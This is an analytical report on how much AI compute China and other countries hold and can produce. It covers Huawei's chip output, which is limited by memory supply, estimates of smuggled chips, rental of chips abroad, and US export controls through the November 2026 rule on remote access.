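A US share of 93% also circulated in July 2026. The broader counts all give much lower shares, but 93% would be plausible for a list of only the very largest sites, where China has little compute.

Smuggling explains much of the difference between China's 5% and its 10%. Just over 5% of the world total of 20 million H100e is a little over 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought another 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million). The world total already includes those chips because they were counted when Nvidia sold them. Counting the median estimate as China's raises its share to between 8% and 9%, and the full range gives a share of about 7% to 13%. Chips from smaller Chinese designers may account for some of the remaining difference. Epoch AI has since added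 one of these designers, Cambricon, to its sales data.

China's 15% in the cluster study is harder to explain. Leaving Google's chips out of the world total would raise China's share, including smuggled chips, from 8–9% to about 11%. The remaining gap could be due to the study's earlier date, since China's share has been falling, or to which systems the researchers happened to find. The cluster study is the weakest of the three for comparing countries because it missed at least four fifths of the world's capacity.

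The customs estimate is the best starting point for a state's stock of chips, since it is recent and measures where the chips are. The mid-2026 figures at the start of this section were calculated by multiplying each state's share in that estimate by a world total of 30 to 33 million H100e.

### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes its own totals in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) operations a second, but totals are comparable only at the same numerical precision, because a chip can do many more 8-bit operations a second than 32-bit ones. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives a national computing programme's target for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS at 32-bit precision. That target includes ordinary servers, so it cannot be compared directly with a count of AI chips.

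For June 2025, the government put the country's "intelligent" computing capacity, meaning capacity for AI, at 788 EFLOPS. This almost certainly refers to 16-bit operations. The 200,000 Nvidia chips in the first Colossus have a combined 16-bit rating of 200 EFLOPS, or one thousandth of an EFLOPS (1 PFLOPS) each. Dividing by that figure gives:

788 EFLOPS ÷ 0.001 EFLOPS per H100 = 788,000 H100e

If the official total counted ordinary 32-bit operations, which an H100 performs at about 67 trillion a second, it would equal nearly 12 million H100e, well over half of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Using 8-bit ratings instead of 16-bit ones would change little, because the H100 and Huawei's main chips are all rated about twice as fast at 8 bits.

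Epoch AI's smuggling study implies a much larger total for China, about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. According to the study, 660,000 smuggled H100e would be roughly a third of the country's compute. Two adjustments remove most of the difference between this total and the official figure.

| | H100e |
|---|---|
| China's total at the end of 2025, implied by the smuggling study | 2.00 million |
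| Smuggled chips | −0.66 million |
| Huawei chips sold in the second half of 2025 | −0.27 million |
| Comparable total for June 2025 | 1.07 million |
| Official total for June 2025 | 0.79 million |
| Difference left over | 0.28 million |

The first adjustment assumes that owners did not report smuggled chips to the government, or that the government left them out of its published figures. The second takes half of Huawei's estimated 2025 sales of 530,000 H100e (You et al.) as its sales for the second half of the year. This may be too low, because sales probably grew during the year.

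Several things could explain the remaining 280,000. Some chips had been sold but not installed by June, and some private data centres may not report to the government. The table also leaves out other imports in the second half of the year. Part of the difference may come from rounding in "roughly a third". Without smuggled chips, the ownership estimate for China is a little over 1 million H100e, and subtracting Huawei's second-half sales leaves almost exactly the official total. The match is partly luck, given how uncertain each number is, but the official figure looks credible as a count of legally acquired chips.

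### Europe, the Gulf, Japan and South Korea

The data for other countries are much poorer. Together these countries have about 18% of the compute supplied since 2022, or 5 to 6 million H100e, so none of them could have more than that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal.

The TRG Datacenters ranking is of some use for individual countries if its impossible figures are excluded. It lists 120,000 H100e for Britain, 72,000 for Finland and 51,000 for Germany in 2025. These figures are plausible but probably too low, because the underlying data miss most clusters. Japan is not in the top ten, so its known clusters totalled less than Germany's 51,000 H100e. France's 2.4 million is not believable as working capacity, because it would have been more than a tenth of the world's total.

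In the Gulf, the ranking's chip counts are a better guide than its compute totals. If each chip were equal to between 1 and 2.5 H100s, the UAE's 188,000 chips would amount to 188,000 to 470,000 H100e, and Saudi Arabia's 54,000 chips to 54,000 to 135,000 H100e. Even these ranges may include chips that had not been delivered by 2025.

The ranking has no comparable chip count for South Korea, whose 5.1 million H100e would have been about a quarter of the world's total. South Korea's working capacity is therefore uncertain, even though its companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The Indian news outlet ABP Live puts India's share of world compute at 1.6% in a Hindi explainer, but the basis for that number is unclear.

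### Location, ownership and use

A chip may be in one country, belong to a company in another and serve users in a third. Amazon owns the 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in Indiana and Mississippi, and their main user is the AI company Anthropic, so the location, owner and main user are all American. When a Malaysian data centre rents Nvidia chips to a Chinese company, the chips' owner may be from a third country.

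Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found similar differences along the whole AI supply chain, which they divided into 137 elements. They recorded which elements each country's companies and territory were connected to. Swiss companies were linked to nine elements, but only one element had production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnam's companies were linked to one, while its territory hosted four. They note that neither kind of link is enough to show government control.

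In peacetime these differences hardly matter to the user, who buys computing power over the network. In a crisis, they affect how much control each government has over the chips. The host country can send police to the data centre or cut off its electricity. The owner's home government can order the company to stop serving certain customers, even from data centres abroad. The user's government may have no power over the chips at all, and its access can end as soon as someone closes the connection.

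A government also has to go through private owners to use much of the compute on its territory. In the clusters that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered, companies' share of the computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities together had less than 20%, so even the American government directly owns little of the compute in the United States.

China's position depends heavily on which of the three measures is used. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes only chips physically moved into China, and its ownership figures also exclude rented compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of the compute available to China in November 2026. China would lose that share if foreign providers cut off access, even if it kept all the chips on its territory.

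## How much AI compute can China make for itself?

Chinese companies will probably make about 1.1 million H100e of AI chips in 2026, and Huawei accounts for roughly 880,000 of that. Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100e. The Chinese total overstates what China could make without imports, because more than two fifths of Huawei's output depends on memory from abroad.

### From wafers to chips

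Analysts usually estimate how many chips a country can make by starting with its fabs. They multiply wafers per month by the number of dies that fit on each wafer and by the yield, then divide by the number of dies in each chip. If there is too little memory or packaging for that many chips, they lower the estimate. Finally, they convert the chips into H100 equivalents (H100e).

Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry, for its processor dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. For the Ascend 950 of 2026, Huawei shrank them to about 400 square millimetres, probably to get a better yield from SMIC, according to Epoch AI's study of the company's chips. As an illustration of how yield depends on size, Epoch AI supposes that 70% of the dies for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres work. That means about 0.26 defects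 per square centimetre, and the formula e^(−DA) then gives these results:

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer (two dies each) | 7 | 25 |
| H100e per wafer | about 6 | about 13 |

The last row counts an Ascend 950 as 0.5 H100e and a 910C as 0.79. SMIC's real yields may be higher, because designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and use the rest. Although the 950 is the slower chip by this measure, a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs because the 950's dies are smaller.

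Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates its output at the 7-nanometre node and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a plan to raise output fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000.

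Even the lower figure would be enough for Huawei. If every wafer yielded 25 chips and a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, 20,000 wafers a month would produce 4.8 million Ascend 950s a year. Huawei will make less than a third of that number, counting chips of all types. Packaging does not seem to be the main limit either, since China has large packaging firms with decades of experience.

### Counting the memory

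Because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the bottleneck, Epoch AI makes its 2026 estimate by adding up Huawei's sources of memory. Its median estimate is 1.5 million chips. The H100e column below is calculated from the ratings above.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
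| HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The stockpile goes back to late 2024, when Chinese companies rushed to buy foreign HBM before American controls took effect. They obtained about 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and their enforcement, according to Patel and colleagues.

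Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of these stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used some of them in about 300,000 older 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but if a fifth of packages failed, Huawei needed 7.6 million to make them. At the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei also used memory smuggled in 2025 in place of some of the stockpile, which left enough for another 150,000 and brings the total to 430,000.

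The estimate of smuggled memory is largely guesswork. Epoch AI divides unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. The largest entry, the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, comes from a press report on Huawei's shipping plans. A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026 matches the total, but it is not a fully independent check because both reports describe the company's plans.

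Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's by Epoch AI's median estimates, and reaches only 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals. So although individual entries could be badly wrong, an error large enough to bring Huawei close to Nvidia is very unlikely.

### Where the two supply models differ

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall to fewer than a million chips a year in 2026, after foreign HBM ran out around the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, however, is nearly double the 2025 figure.

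| | Patel and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips in 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 |
| Stockpile of foreign HBM runs out | around the end of 2025 | during 2026 |
| Chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 240,000 |
| Chips with slower memory in 2026 | not counted | 750,000 |

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI agree closely on how many chips Chinese HBM can support. But the two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its figures for the stockpile and for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis. They also count different chips. Patel and colleagues count 910Cs with 128 gigabytes of memory, while Epoch AI counts a version of the 950DT with 96 gigabytes. Measured in gigabytes, Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese HBM is 28% to 40% lower.

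Most of the disagreement comes from the chips with slower memory. Patel and colleagues considered such memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed one such chip, the 950PR, for the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders with Huawei, and that demand has raised the 950PR's price by about 20%. Chinese companies evidently find the chip useful, though their demand doesn't show that it is good for training.

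Foreign processor dies have become less important than foreign memory. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and most of the chips it shipped in 2024 and 2025 depended on them. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by mid-2026. But at the illustrative yields above, SMIC could make the dies for all 1.5 million chips in the 2026 estimate with about 11,000 wafers a month.

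Other published figures for 2025 differ by as much as a factor of five. The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress China could make only 200,000 advanced chips, while Nvidia told the American government that Huawei would sell a million. Nvidia was asking for permission to sell in China at the time, so it had an interest in making Huawei look strong. Lutnick's figure is far too low for the number of chips Huawei assembled, though it would be easier to defend if he meant chips made without foreign dies or memory.

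### The forecast to 2028

CXMT is expanding its HBM production quickly. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers it uses for HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, and that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it.

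On these assumptions, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone would rise from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under a million in 2028. Nvidia's would rise to nearly 100 million, so Huawei's would still be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, where Huawei would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output.

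Huawei gains so little ground because its chips fall further behind Nvidia's as its memory disadvantage shrinks. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM but gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which leaves a gap of about 100-fold. SMIC's best process in mass production fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

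The 1% is probably too low as a forecast of Huawei's total output, because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. One of those slower-memory chips, the 950PR, provides about three times as much computing power in 2026 as the chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans of more chips like it, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* describes September 2026 plans that include another. The Ascend 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, has memory a quarter as fast as the 960DT's. Huawei seems to plan to keep using slower memory in some of its chips.

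Somala and Bye (2026) summarise Epoch AI's study in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, published on 24 September, and take account of Huawei's new plans. They keep the estimate of 1.5 million chips and the roughly 25-fold gap in 2026. Huawei now aims to make its chips seven times as fast over two generations, up from four times in its earlier plans.

That change makes little difference when measured in H100e. The sevenfold gain applies to 4-bit arithmetic, while H100e counts 8-bit arithmetic, where the gain is 3.6-fold. Huawei also brought the 960DT forward to early 2027. It will be twice as fast as the 950DT, but it will carry 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with up to 144 for the 950DT. As long as memory is the bottleneck, Huawei can make only half as many 960DTs from the same memory supply, so its total computing power stays the same.

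### Cambricon and the other Chinese designers

Huawei made only about half of the AI chips that Chinese designers shipped in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives these figures, which come from the Chinese news site Guancha:

| Designer | Chips shipped in China, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 |
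| Cambricon | 116,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 |
| MetaX | 66,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | about 133,000 |

Other Chinese designers' chips are less powerful on average than Huawei's. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese-made AI compute at about 80%. If that share holds in 2026, the national total will be 1.1 million H100e (Huawei's 880,000 ÷ 0.8).

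Cambricon and the other designers add less to China's capacity than their number suggests, because they compete with Huawei for the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If every designer got as much computing power from a gigabyte as Huawei does, all the Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's forecast would support about 1.5 million H100e in 2028, compared with just under a million for Huawei alone.

### What a full embargo would leave

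If every foreign supplier cut China off and its stockpiles of foreign dies and memory ran out, Huawei could still make the 750,000 chips with slower memory and the 240,000 with Chinese HBM at 2026 production rates. Together they amount to about 500,000 H100e a year, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

Such a flow would do little more than maintain China's present stock of about 3 million H100e. AI chips last roughly three to six years, so maintaining that stock would take between 500,000 and a million H100e of replacements a year once its chips begin to wear out. Many of China's chips are fairly new, so the stock could keep growing for the first year or two.

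In an embargo, SMIC would also have to take over work from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make its data-centre processors and the switches that link its AI chips. Since November 2026, American rules have required foundries and packaging firms anywhere to get a licence before handing over advanced chips to designers that lack approved or authorised status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The phone makers Xiaomi and Oppo also get processors from TSMC. The Chinese government would have to decide how much of SMIC's capacity to take from phones, but Huawei's 990,000 AI chips would need only about 4,000 wafers a month at the yields above.

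The more serious threat is to the machines that process those wafers. China has no EUV machines for mass production, so SMIC prints its densest circuits with DUV machines, mostly from ASML. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of these machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese fabs, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop ASML from maintaining machines in China, updating their software or supplying spare parts. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026.

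Fabs need this help all the time. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) describes chipmaking as constant adjustment, maintenance and updates. When the United States ended an exemption for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants, analysts feared that even slow licensing would disrupt the plants. One expected them to become much less competitive over time even if they got the licences.

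It is uncertain how long SMIC could manage without any service. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives a second-hand estimate that yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. A gradual decline is plausible because repeated DUV exposures stop lining up as a machine drifts out of alignment, so more dies fail.

SMIC could probably absorb a large drop in yield. If its defect rate doubled, the yield of an Ascend 950 die would fall from 35% to 12%, and each wafer would produce 9 chips instead of 25. Making Huawei's 990,000 chips would then take about 12,000 wafers a month, still less than the lowest estimate of SMIC's capacity.

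CXMT has much less room for error in HBM. The HBM it probably supplies to Huawei has eight stacked dies, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of being sound, 66% of stacks work (0.95^8). At 90%, 43% do. CXMT has plenty of ordinary memory wafers, but it needs extra equipment to turn them into HBM. Patel and colleagues report that it stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy machines from Japan for one of the critical steps. An embargo that Japan joined would therefore slow the expansion of Chinese HBM much more than an American embargo alone.

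Japan's participation would also matter for materials. Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires. Photoresist usually keeps for months rather than years, so Chinese fabs can't stockpile it as they stockpiled HBM. If Chinese substitutes weren't good enough for the densest circuits, a shortage could stop SMIC's most advanced lines before the lack of equipment servicing did.

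China would respond to a service ban by repairing its chipmaking machines and copying foreign ones. According to IO+, critics of the MATCH Act warn that Chinese chipmakers could take apart and modify the machines they have, so a ban might not stop China's progress. Huawei has already created a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign tools. But keeping old machines running is easier than building replacements, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

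### Linked systems, cheap power and state money

Huawei's best way to make up for its slow chips is to connect more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that each can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384, and the company says its newer design, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can link up to 8,192. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei showed a working version with 1,024 chips in July 2026.

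Linking chips into large systems can reduce the time they spend waiting for data. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) says that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters of conventional servers. Huawei's own simulation of 100,000 chips suggests that grouping them into systems of about 4,000 could let them achieve 2.75 times as much of their rated speed. If Huawei achieved that in practice and Nvidia made no improvements, the 26-fold gap in 2026 (23 million ÷ 880,000) would shrink to about 9-fold.

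Poor software hinders such gains. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it failed to complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. The software is improving, and DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend.

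Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that cheap energy lets China make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China cannot make that many. Power does not currently limit China's AI compute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 2,100 watts of electricity supply for computing per H100e (170 megawatts ÷ 81,000). At that rate, all the AI chips that Chinese companies make in 2026 would need about 2.3 gigawatts, while China has more than 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity. Cheap power would become an advantage if China could make ten times as many chips.

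Cottier and Bye expect Huawei's Horinger data center to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028, even though Huawei can draw on abundant energy there (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026).

State funding is more likely to change the outcome because it pays for factories that make HBM, the scarce input. China's third national chip fund put $2 billion into CXMT. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case for 2030 in which Chinese firms start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, compared with about a million from Chinese HBM in 2028. This calculation is very rough, and even that output would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. But China would be much better prepared for an embargo that began in 2030 than for one that began in 2026. The expansion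 depends on tools that an embargo would cut off, so an earlier embargo could prevent much of it.

### Supplying most of the home market

TrendForce expects Chinese designers to supply nearly 90% of the AI chips sold in China in 2026, up from 45% in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. In December 2025, TrendForce had forecast only about 50%. The new forecast is plausible because Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in the first half of 2026 and Beijing has encouraged companies to buy Chinese ones.

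Chinese companies may not get all the chips they want even if Chinese designers reach a 90% share of sales, because total sales could shrink. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by about 83%. If their share of sales doubles from 45% to 90%, total sales in China must fall by about 8% (0.45 × 1.83 ÷ 0.90 = 0.915).

The forecast is also for the number of chips, not their computing power. Huawei's output grew by about two thirds between 2025 and 2026, from 530,000 to 880,000 H100 equivalents, while the computing power sold worldwide has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. Chinese designers could therefore supply every AI chip sold in China in 2026 and still provide less than 5% of the world's new AI compute. Huawei acknowledged in September that its production was too small to meet Chinese demand.

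## How much foreign compute can China still reach under export controls?

In late 2026 Chinese companies were probably renting between 750,000 and 1 million H100e in other countries. Smugglers had also brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, though the total could be less than half or more than double that. Licensed sales of foreign AI chips had almost stopped.

### How licensed sales dried up

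On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes American export controls, released the first broad restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. According to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022), the same package restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers and barred Americans from helping Chinese fabs make certain advanced chips. But the chip restrictions applied only to chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which had slower links than the H100 but did 8-bit arithmetic just as fast, so China lost almost no compute as measured in H100e.

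In October 2023 BIS replaced its link-speed test with one for performance density, which is computing power relative to die size. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers routing chips through them (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so counts as 0.15 H100e. It has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100, so it is much better suited to running models than to training them.

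China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States required a licence for them in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts their computing power at about 220,000 H100e, which works out at roughly 1.5 million chips and $82,000 per H100e. Smuggled chips were far cheaper per H100e. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts into 44,000 H100e, or about $23,000 each. H100e doesn't count memory, the H20's main attraction, but a company that wanted to train models had a strong reason to buy smuggled chips.

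Some other decisions had little effect on the legal supply of finished chips. The Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, which mainly affected China's own chipmaking. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and limited how many some countries could receive, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). The United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports.

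The United States next loosened its controls on Nvidia's H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such sales to China with case-by-case review. Under the rule, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of the shipments to American users or take foundry capacity away from American orders. A third party must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

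Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in the first half of 2026. If Beijing began to welcome the H200, the 50% cap could become a tight limit, because it is tied to American purchases and American customers are moving to newer chips.

### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling in two ways, from the chips that go missing outside China and from the grey market inside China. A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supplier and reach a user, so the two methods should produce similar estimates.

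Epoch AI listed the cases of missing chips that prosecutors and journalists described in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers (141,000 H100e) through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 chips (111,000 H100e) unaccounted for. The allegations are largely unproven, and Megaspeed's missing chips may not have gone to China.

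Epoch AI then adjusts the list. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also takes off about 20% for inaccurate reports. With 75% of the Supermicro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and 30,000 H100e from the smaller cases, a simplified version of the calculation is:

(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 = 153,000 H100e

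This covers only smuggling that has come to light, so the last step is to divide by the share that investigators and journalists detect.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled by the end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation, which varies every uncertain input at random, gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI's central value of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but a detection rate of 10% is still possible.

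Epoch AI estimates the grey market by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are 75 sellers and about 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in all. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers, which raises the total to roughly 145,000.

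For April to July 2025, the method allows for much larger dealers because the Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, had moved almost $400 million worth of chips. Over both years, it gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips, and estimates 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either simulation's because the averaging treats their errors as independent, so an overestimate in one often cancels an underestimate in the other. But both simulations rely on much of the same journalism and share a few cases, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

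Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally imported or domestically produced about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up 35% of China's total at the median, 19% at the low end and 57% at the high end.

Two earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one for 2024, and ChinaTalk used their result as the starting point for its 2025 projection.

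| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | not covered | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | uses CNAS | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | not covered | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | not covered | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The figures are medians, so the two years do not add up exactly to the total. Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's powerful Blackwells. The three estimates roughly agree, but this is weak evidence because Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on CNAS's.

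Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found roughly $3.2 billion of servers in China's import records that do not appear in Malaysia's export records. Importers have little reason to hide controlled chips from Chinese customs, because selling them is legal inside China. The Supermicro case and the Financial Times report imply prices of $18,000 to $23,000 per H100e. At those prices, the unmatched servers would hold 140,000 to 180,000 H100e.

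Some of them may contain no AI chips, and smugglers also use other routes. The check makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more credible but can't show whether 400,000 or a million is closer to the true number.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies cannot avoid the controls by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) repeated that such sales need a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese. However, BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because this is a service and the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

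A large rental business grew on this basis. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips as demand moved out of China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and rented them to large Chinese technology companies.

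The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* takes these figures from a Nikkei Asia report and does not explain how the institute reached them. ChinaTalk's estimate for November 2026 is close, at about a fifth.

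If China has about 3 million H100e on its territory and rented compute makes up a fifth to a quarter of its total, Chinese customers rent 750,000 to 1 million H100e. All countries other than the United States and China have 5 to 6 million combined, so Chinese customers would be using up to a fifth of that, or less if they rent some of their compute in the United States. That share is large but believable for a region that built many of its data centres for this trade. The forecast for 2027 will be too high if the United States stops these rentals.

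### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the first American rule written specifically to restrict this rental trade. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that remotely supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS will review applications case by case rather than ban the trade outright.

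National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 15,832 units (1,979 × 8), so a data centre reaches the threshold at about 758 H100e. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

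Data centres that pool their computing power count as one towards the threshold, so Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected data centres to rent 1 million H100e from sites just below it. They could still run models on these scattered chips but could hardly train a large one.

Chip sellers now have to find out who uses the data centres they supply. They must keep records of how an operator checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, and operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Holland & Knight point out that the rule can also apply when a non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company.

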